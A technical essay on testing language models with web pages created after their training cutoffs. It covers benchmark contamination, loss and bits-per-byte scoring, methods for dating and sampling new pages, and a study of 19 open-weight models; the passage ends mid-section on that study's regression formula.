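# Testing language models on web pages created after their training cutoff

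## Contamination, training cutoffs and how prediction of unseen text is scored

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Testing the model on web pages created after that collection closed is meant to show how well it handles text that was not in the collection. The model cannot have memorised a page that did not yet exist, so a good score should come from ability rather than recall, unless the page repeats old text or the collection closed later than the developer says, as may happen.

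Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token of the collected text. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets but follows instructions poorly. The second stage turns the base model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the usual measure of text prediction, does not depend on this second stage.

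A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues) describes it as a strict boundary to what the model can know without outside sources, and warns of the errors that result when the boundary is unknown. A model's effective cutoff for a given source, the date up to which it shows knowledge of that source, can differ from the stated cutoff. A post-cutoff page is one created after the cutoff of every model under test, so whether a page qualifies depends on which models are tested. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), for example, scored nine models on human-written puzzles sorted by posting date, but three of the nine (Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) have stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, so even the newest puzzles were not post-cutoff for them.

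### How tests get into the training data

Microsoft AI (2026) reports pretraining its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other material, which is more than anyone could read. Such collections come from the same web that hosts public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists three ways benchmark material gets into training data: web pages quote benchmark items, developers generate synthetic data from benchmark problems, and public datasets include the parts that their makers had set aside for evaluation.

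Contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in a model's training data, is common. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 432 reports of it, 317 of which concern test sets. Thirty-five of the reports are about a single corpus, C4, a cleaned extract of the public web archive Common Crawl. The K2-Horizon developers found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of their sources, but even that small a share can include an entire benchmark. HumanEval, a standard programming test, has only 164 problems, which can all fit in one file.

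A model's score on a few hundred test items is meant to estimate how well it would do on all the similar items a user might bring. When contamination puts the answers to those few hundred in the training data, the score is no longer a good estimate of performance on the rest. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested base models for contamination by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, letting them run on past the answer, and checking whether the continuation matched other items of the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, including a typing error in one of them, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with the right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

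They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last among the four models compared, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points. ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked items unaided, so 16.6 points is closer to an upper bound on what the detected leaks contributed than to an estimate of it. The probe may also miss leaks, since a model that recites nothing may still have had the test in its training data.

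With access to the training data, a string search can find verbatim copies of test items, but paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but pose the same task or supply the idea needed to solve it. One benchmark problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all of the second-stage data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. None of the filters they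 reproduced from published model releases removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To test whether paraphrases inflate scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on artificial paraphrases of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at about the rate they had estimated for real corpora (4 items in 10,000). Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In their main experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to one test. I think this evidence is weaker for MuSR than for the other benchmarks, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the related benchmark used for comparison.

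Answers can also leak without their questions. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item, including bare answers, reworded items, and items with extra material around them. When they continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large on altered copies of summarisation tests, most kinds of copy raised scores, but the reference summaries alone did not. Text of the same kind from outside the test often helped about as much as the test itself. The result may not hold for today's models, because GPT-2 Large is a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Still, a gain after exposure can come from familiarity with a genre.

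Palavalli and colleagues do not count test questions that appear in training data without their answers as contamination, except in tests of text prediction. That exception applies to most of what follows. When the task is to predict a page, the page is both the question and the answer, so any earlier copy of its text in the training data contaminates the test.

### Holding text back

The usual remedy in machine learning is a holdout, a portion of the data kept out of training and used only for testing. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma* that developers commonly take the holdout from the model's own pretraining corpus. A random split of one crawl makes a weak holdout, because the web is full of copies and some of them end up on both sides of the split. Researchers therefore proposed a temporal holdout, which contains only material created after a chosen day. Newly written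 text has no earlier copy that could end up in the training data.

Removing duplicates before a random split can still leave test documents that largely repeat training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, removed duplicates before drawing 1% of its documents at random. In 51 of the 2,944 documents drawn, at least 90% of the five-word sequences also occurred on the training side. Some were the same newspaper issue under two library identifiers, and others were the same book from two scanners. Web pages have a similar problem. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing sites, points to sites that criminals build from the same kit.

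The best figures cited here for directly comparing splits by date with random splits come from malware detection. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) tests programs that classify malicious software from pictures of its code. With a split by date, 2.3% of test items had a near-duplicate in the training set, against 17 to 18% with random splits of the same size. Accuracy was 21% with the split by date and 45% with random splits. The paper does not attribute the whole gap to duplicates, because the later malware also differed from the earlier malware. The same ambiguity affects tests on web text, because the web's content and style change over time.

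### Two ways to test on a new page

One can test a model by writing questions about a new page, or collecting new questions, and marking its answers. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use recently released questions and programming problems, and AntiLeak-Bench builds its questions from facts that only recently became true. The scores are easy to interpret, but someone has to produce the questions and a reliable answer key, and the model has to understand the task. Base models often fail to understand it for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

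The alternative is to run the page through the model and record how much probability it gave to each token that came next. This needs no questions or answer key, and a single page supplies a thousand or so predictions. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) chose it for that reason in *Uncheatable Eval* and scored 80 base models on text published shortly before the test. Ivanov did much the same in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, using only text from after all of their training cutoffs. But the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models often do not provide.

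Prediction tests measure the skill that pretraining optimises. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a coding scheme can give short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones, so the better a model predicts a page, the fewer bits are needed to store it.

### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

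If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Log loss is the average of these losses over all *N* tokens of the text. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

log loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of log loss. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4, equivalent to a uniform guess among about 7.4 tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

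Perplexity per token depends on *N*, the number of tokens, which varies for the same text because each model family has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. For a standard sample of Wikipedia text, Taylor and McCoy counted 288,768 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer and 328,704 with Mixtral's, which is 13.8% more. Smaller pieces are easier to predict individually, so Mixtral's perplexity per token is misleadingly low. Using Llama 3's token count for every model raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99 and that of Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90, which gave Gemma the better (lower) score.

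Bits per byte avoids the choice of a reference tokenizer. It takes the total loss on the text, converts it from nats to bits by dividing by ln 2, and spreads it over the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the formula in this form:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Take a page of 4,500 bytes and two models. The denominator is 4,500 × 0.693, or about 3,119, for both.

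| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 900 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Total loss (nats) | 2,000 | 1,980 |
| Bits per byte | 0.641 | 0.635 |

Model B predicts the page better than Model A, although its loss per token is higher and its perplexity looks clearly worse. The models should be compared by their total loss over the page, and B's total is lower because it predicts fewer tokens. In principle, B could compress the page to about 357 bytes and A to about 361.

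Tan and colleagues report that last quantity as a percentage of the original size, and multiplying their percentages by 0.08 gives bits per byte. Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte, over 14 kinds of text, but its score was 0.25 bits per byte on C++ code and 0.73 on English fiction. A difference between two models is therefore meaningful only if both were scored on the same text, or at least the same mixture of kinds of text.

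Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) collects examples and objects that the score still depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes per byte and how many bits the model needs to encode each token. Magnusson and colleagues also regard dividing by bytes as a partial fix and would rather give all models the same vocabulary, but that is only possible when the models are trained for the experiment. When comparing finished models, the objection seems minor to me, because a finished model always works with its tokenizer and we want to score the two together.

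Cutting texts off at a token limit can distort comparisons between models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) scored models on recent pages from an August 2026 crawl, using at most 1,024 tokens of each text. The paper notes that models with different tokenizers can then be scored on different stretches of the same page. Later parts of a document are easier to predict because more context precedes them, so the difference can shift the results. Tan and colleagues guard against this by shortening every sample until it fits a common limit under eight tokenizers, then giving all models the same text.

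## How a test set of new web pages is built

The first step in building a temporal holdout is to choose a date that every page must be newer than. The obvious candidate is the stated training cutoff of the newest model under test, but that relies on the developer's word. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) suggests using text from after the model's release instead, and *LatestEval* (2023) did this with Wikipedia text from after April 2023, when all of its models were already out. A model whose weights don't change after release cannot have trained on later text. But if a model comes out six months after its cutoff, the release-date rule discards six months of pages that would otherwise have qualified.

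The remaining steps are to collect candidate pages, date them, extract their main text, filter it by language and quality, remove copies, sample evenly across sites, freeze the result and score it. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that covers most of this. The pipeline measures how much new web text is AI-generated, but nearly all of its steps would also work for testing models.

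Dolezal and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of past copies of web pages, which has an index of everything it holds. They adapted the method that Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) used in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* to collect 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021. They grouped addresses by the month of their first capture and aimed for 10,000 a month. They allowed one address per host, the part of a web address before the first single slash, and dropped addresses more than three levels deep. The first capture had to be a working HTML page. The index is in alphabetical order, so they shuffled each month's addresses before drawing from them.

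They then downloaded the oldest saved copy of each page, extracted its main text, and kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. Using the oldest copy matters because the capture date applies only to the text in that copy. A prediction test would be better with more than a paragraph of context.

### What a registration date shows

A simple way to find new pages is to look for new sites. Anyone who wants a domain name such as example.com has to register it, which leaves several public traces. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) used three of these traces to find new domains within hours.

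Registry records are the most direct source for a domain's creation date, which anyone can look up through the WHOIS service or a newer protocol called RDAP. But each lookup requires already knowing the domain name, and rate limits make millions of lookups slow.

New domain names can be found by comparing zone files, which list every domain under an ending such as .com that has a working entry in the internet's address system. ICANN, which oversees the generic endings, coordinates researchers' access to daily copies, so a name that is in today's file but was not in yesterday's is probably a new registration. Some files come out days late, and many countries, including the UK, France and Canada, do not publish theirs at all. Sommese and colleagues also found that at least 1% of new domains appear and disappear between one daily file and the next, so the files never list them. This matters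 little for a test set, because a site that lasts a few hours rarely has much text.

Certificate logs can reveal new domains sooner than zone files. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and issuers record certificates in public logs. From November 2023 to January 2024, 42% of new domains appeared in these logs before they reached a zone file, and Sommese and colleagues detected half of those within 45 minutes of registration. But a certificate is weaker evidence of registration than a registry record. Issuers may reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain for up to 398 days, so some certificates are issued for domains that have already lapsed. The researchers therefore checked the domains against their RDAP registration records, which they obtained for about 97% of them.

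A page published under a site's present registration cannot be older than that registration. It may be much newer, since an owner can leave a domain empty for a year. The text on the page may be older than the registration, because the owner may have moved it from another site.

The more serious weakness is that when a domain name lapses and someone else registers it, the registry gives it a new creation date. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues built EchoLoc to find such cases. For each domain listed as newly registered, it searches older WHOIS records for the same name with an earlier creation date. Between 11 July and 12 August 2025, it processed 144.6 million registrations and identified 1.5 million as re-registrations, about 46,600 a day.

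The share of new registrations that are second-hand is probably much higher than the 1% those counts imply. The paper describes the 144.6 million as "new" registrations in one place and as total WHOIS registrations in another, and the number is too large to be new names alone. Sommese and colleagues counted 16.3 million new names in three months across all the generic endings they followed, including 8.47 million in .com, or about 2.9 million per 32 days. EchoLoc found 746,717 re-registrations in .com over its 32 days. If people were registering .com names in 2025 at about the rate of early 2024, roughly a quarter of the "new" ones had existed before.

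More than half of the re-registered domains were first registered in 2023 or later, and over 210,000 had been through the cycle at least twice. One of the older domains, squirrel-run.com, was first registered in 1998 and hosted a golf club's site for nearly two decades, but it now offers a slot-machine app for download. Its text is new even though its name is old, so a test set could include it without harm. But a new owner might instead restore a previous site's pages, perhaps from an archive, to keep its visitors and search ranking, and the text would then be years older than the new registry date. A tester can guard against this by running the same search of historical records as EchoLoc and excluding every previously registered domain. This also excludes some usable sites, but new domains are plentiful.

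### What a first capture shows

The tester has to date the individual page when it is a new article on an old newspaper's site or part of a new blog on a large hosting platform, because the domain's registration date doesn't show when the page was created. The usual evidence is the page's first copy in a web archive.

An archive capture proves that a page existed on that day, but the page may be years older. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a dataset of images from the web, correctly calls the earliest archive date "only an upper bound" on when a page was created. Test builders need a lower bound, which would guarantee that the page is not older than the threshold.

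The gap between the two depends on how quickly and how completely archives find pages. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) put the delay at a few hours to more than a year, and some archives waited a further 6 to 12 months before releasing new captures. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) found at least one archived copy for 35% to 90% of addresses, depending on whether the addresses came from a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link shortener or search engines. Archives have grown since then, but the image audit found a Wayback Machine capture for only 22.7% of the million image addresses it looked up. Images may well be archived less often than pages.

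A made-up example shows how delay lets old pages in. Suppose that an archive's crawler makes one round a month and finds any page it has not yet saved with probability 0.3. The probability that a page has escaped six rounds is 0.7^6, or about 12%. That figure describes one old page. The tester wants to know something else, namely how many of this month's first captures are old, and this depends on how many old uncaptured pages are still out there. If 1,000 new pages appear every month and the process has been running for a long time, the month looks like this:

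| Rounds the page has already escaped | Uncaptured pages before this round | First captures in this round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 300 |
| One to five | 1,941 | 582 |
| Six or more | 392 | 118 |

Here 118 of the 1,000 first captures are at least six months old, again 12%. The two figures agree only because the number of new pages is constant and the crawler is equally likely to capture any uncaptured page. Suppose the archive then adds a large old site with 20,000 uncaptured pages that its crawler could not reach before. At the same probability, it saves 6,000 of them in the first month, so 6,118 of the 7,000 first captures are old. The share of old pages in the sample rises from 12% to 87%, although nothing about the new pages has changed. Something similar probably happens on a smaller scale whenever an archive expands, and Dolezal and colleagues mention the Internet Archive's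 growing crawl capacity as a bias that their sampling method has to counter.

The tester can exclude more old pages by leaving a gap, accepting only pages first captured several months after the threshold. In the steady version of the example, the share of pages from before the threshold falls by 30% with each month of gap and drops below 1% after 13 months. But real pages differ in how easy they are to find, so a gap removes the easily found old pages and leaves the obscure ones. A page deep inside a site with few links to it might have a 0.02 probability of being captured each month, which gives it a 0.77 probability of still being uncaptured after 13 months.

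The public archive Common Crawl can serve as a second source of first captures. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* describes its snapshots as roughly monthly. A page in the latest snapshot may be any age, because each snapshot mixes old and new pages. If the page is missing from all earlier snapshots, that is only weak evidence that it is new, because each snapshot covers only part of the web.

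### What a page says about its own age

Many sites state when a page was published. The date may be visible on the page, or it may be in the page's HTML, the site's feed (a machine-readable list of recent items) or its sitemap (a file that lists the site's pages for search engines). On news sites and blogs, these dates are often exact to the minute.

Most web pages have no machine-readable publication date. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found a publication-date field in 10% to 15% of them. It warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web. They presumably come mostly from publishing software that fills in the field automatically, so a test set that requires the field will overrepresent articles.

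Publishers such as shops and advice sites may also update one sentence and move the date forward to make a page look new. Web servers can report when a file last changed, but SalahEldeen and Nelson found these reports highly unreliable, because many servers are set to give a recent date so that search engines keep coming back. Even an accurate date can be ambiguous, since a program cannot tell whether 03/04 means March or April without knowing the country.

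Of these errors, a date that is too recent does more damage, because it can let an old page into the test set, and the model may have trained on that page. When a new page's date is too old, the tester drops the page and loses only one candidate. Unfortunately, most reasons for changing a date are reasons to make it more recent.

### Combining the signals

Each signal gives either a minimum or maximum for the page's age, or an unverified estimate of it, so it helps to combine them.

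| Evidence | What it shows | Main ways it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration date | The page is no older than this | The name had an earlier registration |
| First archive capture | The page is at least this old | The archive found it late |
| Dated link or post that points to the page | The page is at least this old | The link came long after the page |
| Date on the page, in a feed or in a sitemap | When the publisher says it appeared | Later edits, deliberate redating |

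If a domain was first registered on 3 March 2026 and the Wayback Machine first captured one of its pages on 20 April, the page appeared during those 48 days and qualifies for any threshold up to 3 March. A stated date of 12 April would fit that period and could serve as the best single estimate. A stated date of 5 January would suggest that the owner had moved the page from somewhere else, so the tester should drop it.

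Pages on old sites have no such lower limit, so the tester has to require two imperfect signals, the first capture and the stated date, to agree. Of the 1,000 first captures in the table above, 118 were of pages at least six months old, which count as old pages if the threshold lies six months back. If one page in eight has a date field, new pages state their dates correctly, and one dated old page in twenty has a falsely recent date, then requiring a recent stated date leaves about 110 new pages and, on average, fewer than one old page. This reduces the share of old pages from 12% to below 1% but discards almost nine-tenths of the sample.

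This calculation is optimistic because it treats the two errors as independent. When a site redesigns its pages, it may give them both new addresses and new dates. The archive has no record of the new addresses, so both signals wrongly indicate that the pages are new. Comparing the text with older crawls can catch such cases.

SalahEldeen and Nelson tested how well a combination of traces can date a web page. Their program looked up each page in web archives, Google's crawl dates, a search engine for Twitter posts and the link shortener Bitly. It also read the server's last-modified date and searched for other pages that linked to the page. For 1,200 pages with known dates, it produced an estimate for 75.9% and gave the exact day for 32.8%. Archives alone would have done much worse, since they gave the closest estimate for 152 of the 910 pages with a result, compared with 370 for Google and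 236 for the Twitter search. The "known" dates came largely from feeds, sitemaps and page templates, so for most of the pages the experiment measured agreement with the publishers' stated dates. The experiment is from 2013, and a program today would need other sources in place of some of these services.

A page that changes often, such as a site's front page, needs more than one date. SalahEldeen and Nelson describe earlier work by Jatowt and colleagues, who dated each block of a page separately. They searched the page's archived versions, halving the range each time, until they found the first version that contained the block. A tester could use the same method to include a new paragraph from an old page, although most will find it easier to leave such pages out.

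### From saved page to test text

A saved web page is mostly code, menus, cookie notices and links, so the tester has to extract the main text. Common Crawl provides a text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too much of this clutter. To build a training set of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, they instead extracted the text from the raw pages with a program called Trafilatura. Small models trained on that text did better on benchmarks than models trained on Common Crawl's version.

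Menus and legal notices are nearly the same on thousands of pages, so models predict them easily. Leaving them in a test set probably lowers every model's loss, but the lower loss is little evidence of how the models handle an article. Requiring a minimum length of main text removes some of the pages that contain only menus and notices. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) required at least 500 characters of main text in their sample of Common Crawl, which excluded navigation and login pages.

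The choice of extraction program can also favour one model over another. Each program leaves its own traces in the text, such as how it handles line breaks, tables or captions, and a model learns the traces in its training data. When the company Magic compared its own models with open ones in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it deliberately built its test sets with a different extraction program from the one it used for its training data. An outside tester usually does not know which program each developer used, but could score a small sample under two programs and check that the ranking stays the same, a precaution that takes little work.

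The next step is to filter the pages by language and quality. Penedo and colleagues kept a page if a classifier gave English a score of at least 0.65. They also blocked a list of adult sites and applied rules against repetitive or badly formed text. A tester who copies these rules gets text that resembles what developers train on. Looser rules produce a set closer to the actual web, but it also contains keyword lists and garbled machine output, and a low loss on such text is hard to interpret. Either choice is defensible as long as the tester uses the same rules for every model and every month.

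The tester also removes near-duplicates, both within the set and against older crawls. This can lower the quality of the set. When Penedo and colleagues removed everything from a 2013 snapshot that also appeared in later ones, about 10% of the data remained, and it was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. The good pages had been in many snapshots because they were still online years later. New pages are compared with older text instead, so the effect may be weaker, but it is worth reading a sample of what is left.

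### Which sites end up in the sample

Large sites publish far more pages than small ones, so a simple random sample of new pages can include thousands from the same few shops or news agencies. These pages share templates and house style, so a tester learns less from a thousand of them than from a thousand pages on different sites.

Dolezal and colleagues allowed only one address per host, so a newspaper with 50,000 new articles counts as much as a plumber's site with one new page. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers according to how many links point to them and how important the linking sites are. They included every domain in the top tier, sampled domains from the others, and then drew random pages from each selected domain. They weighted the results by the number of pages each tier has on the web.

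In August 2026, the two least connected tiers contained 99% of domains but only 70.5% of pages. They consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which make up almost all of a sample with one page per domain. Such a sample also contains more machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected one.

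Weights can only roughly restore the balance. If the tester draws one page from a site with 2,000 new pages and one from a site with two, the first page has to count a thousand times as much as the second, so a few pages largely determine the average. Drawing several pages from each large site, up to some limit, is a better compromise.

The choice of date signal changes the sample even more than the sampling rule does. A test set built from new registrations contains only sites that have had little time to attract links or readers, and many have no content. Muzammil and colleagues grouped re-registered sites by appearance and found that the largest group was unfinished sites, often a white page with a few words. Gambling sites and news sites came next, and there were also parking pages, which a registrar shows until the owner puts something up, and pages announcing an upcoming launch. Of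 the re-registered domains that customers of the security company Infoblox had tried to visit, 13.9% were malicious. These figures cover only re-registered domains, and domains registered for the first time may be somewhat cleaner. New domains lean towards commerce. In Sommese and colleagues' count, .shop was the most common ending after .com, with 775,253 new names in three months.

Quality filters remove parked and empty pages, but the remaining pages are still mostly new shops and don't represent the web as a whole. News, discussion and reference material appear mostly on sites that have existed for years, so to include them the tester has to rely on first captures or stated dates. Even then, sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented, because Common Crawl saves only pages that are open to everyone. In 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from indexing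 most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit data from the Wayback Machine, according to a report in The Verge that Willison quoted on his weblog.

All of this affects the score because loss depends strongly on the kind of text, as Tan and colleagues' figures for code and fiction showed. Two test sets from the same month, one from new domains and one from dated articles on old sites, can therefore give the same model quite different scores even if neither is contaminated. Reporting the two scores separately makes sense because a result that holds on both shops and newspapers is more convincing than an average over an arbitrary mixture.

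If the tester also collects older pages for comparison, they should go through the same steps. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* recommends matching the source, format and length of the texts. Comparing old encyclopedia articles with new shop pages would mostly measure the effect of page type, not age.

### Freezing the set and scoring it

Web pages change and disappear, so the tester has to save a snapshot of each page at the time of collection. The snapshot contains the raw page, the extracted text, the download time and the evidence for the page's date. It should also record the version of the extraction program, because an update can change the text slightly. All models then receive identical text, including models released after the original pages have disappeared.

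The software that runs the models can introduce errors when the tester scores the frozen set. Magic found faults in some components that compute token probabilities for open models, and asked an outside company, Fireworks, to verify the figures. Such a fault may go unnoticed in ordinary use because the model still writes sensible sentences, but it may change a comparison between models that differ by a few hundredths of a bit per byte.

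Other researchers can only repeat the test exactly if they have the same texts, and copyright often prevents the tester from publishing them. Ivanov, for example, published scraping scripts and offered the data on request, warning that rerunning the scripts might not produce identical data. The longer one waits, the less a rerun will recover, because pages disappear. SalahEldeen and Nelson report that about 11% of material shared online about major events was gone within a year. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study of 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, dating back to 1996, in which about 65% no longer worked in 2023.

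The losses are also uneven across types of site. Of the domains that Sommese and colleagues saw appear and disappear within a day, more than half were gone within six hours, and such short-lived domains are often fraudulent. Scraping the same new domains again a few months later would therefore return proportionally fewer scams and more businesses. A model's score might change simply because many of the scam pages had gone.

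For pages in the Wayback Machine, the tester can publish the address and exact time of each capture instead of the text, together with a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. Others can then download the same captures, run the same version of the extraction program and check that their hashes match. This works only while the archive keeps the captures available, and it limits the test set to pages the archive saved, which leaves gaps in coverage.

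## The case for testing on new pages

People outside an AI company can rarely find out whether its model trained on a given text. Developers of closed models treat their training data as a trade secret, as *LatestEval* points out, so outsiders cannot search the data for test items or remove them. Dates are much easier to check. If a page is newer than a model's release, a tester can rule out that the model trained on that page without relying on the company.

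Even when a page was created between the stated cutoff and the model's release, the tester has to trust the developer only about the cutoff date. This requires less trust than a claim that the developer removed every copy of a benchmark from trillions of training tokens.

Supporters of the method differ on how much a recent publication date proves. The strongest claim appears on Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, the live version of Tan and colleagues' test. Its makers call it "immune to data leaks" because the texts are only a week or two old, and they made the same argument in the May 2024 notes to their first software release, *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024). *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression* (2025), which introduces a leaderboard for Danish, English and Python text, claims only to avoid most contamination. Tan and colleagues have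 also become more careful, writing in their September 2026 paper that new text reduces the risk of contamination but that a recent publication date alone does not make a test set clean.

A page written after the training cutoff can still contain text the model saw in training, because it may quote an older page. But a quotation usually contaminates only part of one page, while a leaked benchmark file can contaminate every item in the test.

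### Renewal, shared use and variety

Any public test set becomes less reliable over time, because crawlers collect it and it ends up in the training data of later models. Writing a new benchmark by hand is slow and expensive, but replacing a set of web pages takes days. Between 1 and 8 July 2023, the *LatestEval* pipeline gathered text from three sites: 2,150 scientific papers, 525 BBC articles and 951 project descriptions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

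Replacing a test set only helps if the new set ranks models the same way as the old one, and Tan and colleagues' figures allow a check. Their paper uses 7,000 texts from July 2026, 500 of each of 14 kinds. The leaderboard, which lists a model dated 31 October 2026, evidently uses different texts, because Gemma-4-31B scores worse there on Python code and better on C++. Twenty of the 25 models in the paper's main table also appear on the leaderboard under the same names. All twenty have worse averages there, by 0.28 to 0.34 percentage points, but their order is almost the same. Only Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Ministral-3-14B, which had been 0.01 points apart, changed places. So a new set from the same sources can replace the old one for ranking models, but scores from the two sets are not comparable.

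A single set of new pages can also test every model older than those pages. Uncheatable Eval lists Llama-2-13B, from July 2023, alongside models from autumn 2026. Llama-2-13B compresses the texts to 7.53% of their size on average. Ministral-3-3B, from December 2025 according to its name, does slightly better at 7.47%, with less than a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A benchmark published in late 2023 could not support this comparison, because only the newer model could have trained on it. New pages can still favor the newer model, because they discuss events and products closer to those in its training data.

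The last reason to use new web pages is that they weren't written to test language models. Test authors write questions that have one correct answer and are easy to mark, and developers can then train on similar questions until their models are good at that format. Predicting the text of a plumber's price list or a match report well takes some grammar, some knowledge of the subject and sometimes a little arithmetic. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this kind of test needs no prompt, because the wording of a prompt can change a benchmark result a lot. It cites Google's Gemini, which beat its rivals with customised prompts but not with simple ones.

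Varied text can also show differences that an average hides. In Tan and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B and RWKV7-G1J-7.2B have similar overall scores, 6.59% and 6.71%. But RWKV is better on English fiction (9.69% against 10.15%), and Qwen is better on computer science papers (6.76% against 7.05%).

Uncheatable Eval also claims that nobody can game the test, which is too strong. All 14 kinds of text come from a handful of well-known sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia, BBC News and the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv. A developer who trained heavily on older text from those sources would do better on next month's test without having seen any of it. The model would be better at predicting new BBC articles, for example, but its higher score would be weak evidence that it predicts the rest of the web better. Drawing pages from thousands of sites would make this kind of targeting much harder.

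### Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight models

The most prominent recent use of post-cutoff text came out of a policy debate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI published a loss curve for 13 of its own models with the proposal. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), so other developers cannot add their models to the curve.

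Pachocki acknowledged that comparing labs would be difficult (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) includes a call for every leading developer to publish its scores, ideally in a form that allows comparison across models. New public text is one way to make that comparison, since anyone can run it through any model that provides its token probabilities.

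Ivanov used such text to examine an objection to the proposal, that models with the same perplexity will keep getting more capable because of advances outside pretraining. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These are all the models that had both an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the available machine. The research group Epoch AI produces the ECI by combining results from many benchmarks into one number.

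Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear function that predicts the ECI score of the finished reasoning model:

ECI score = *a* − *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date (in years)

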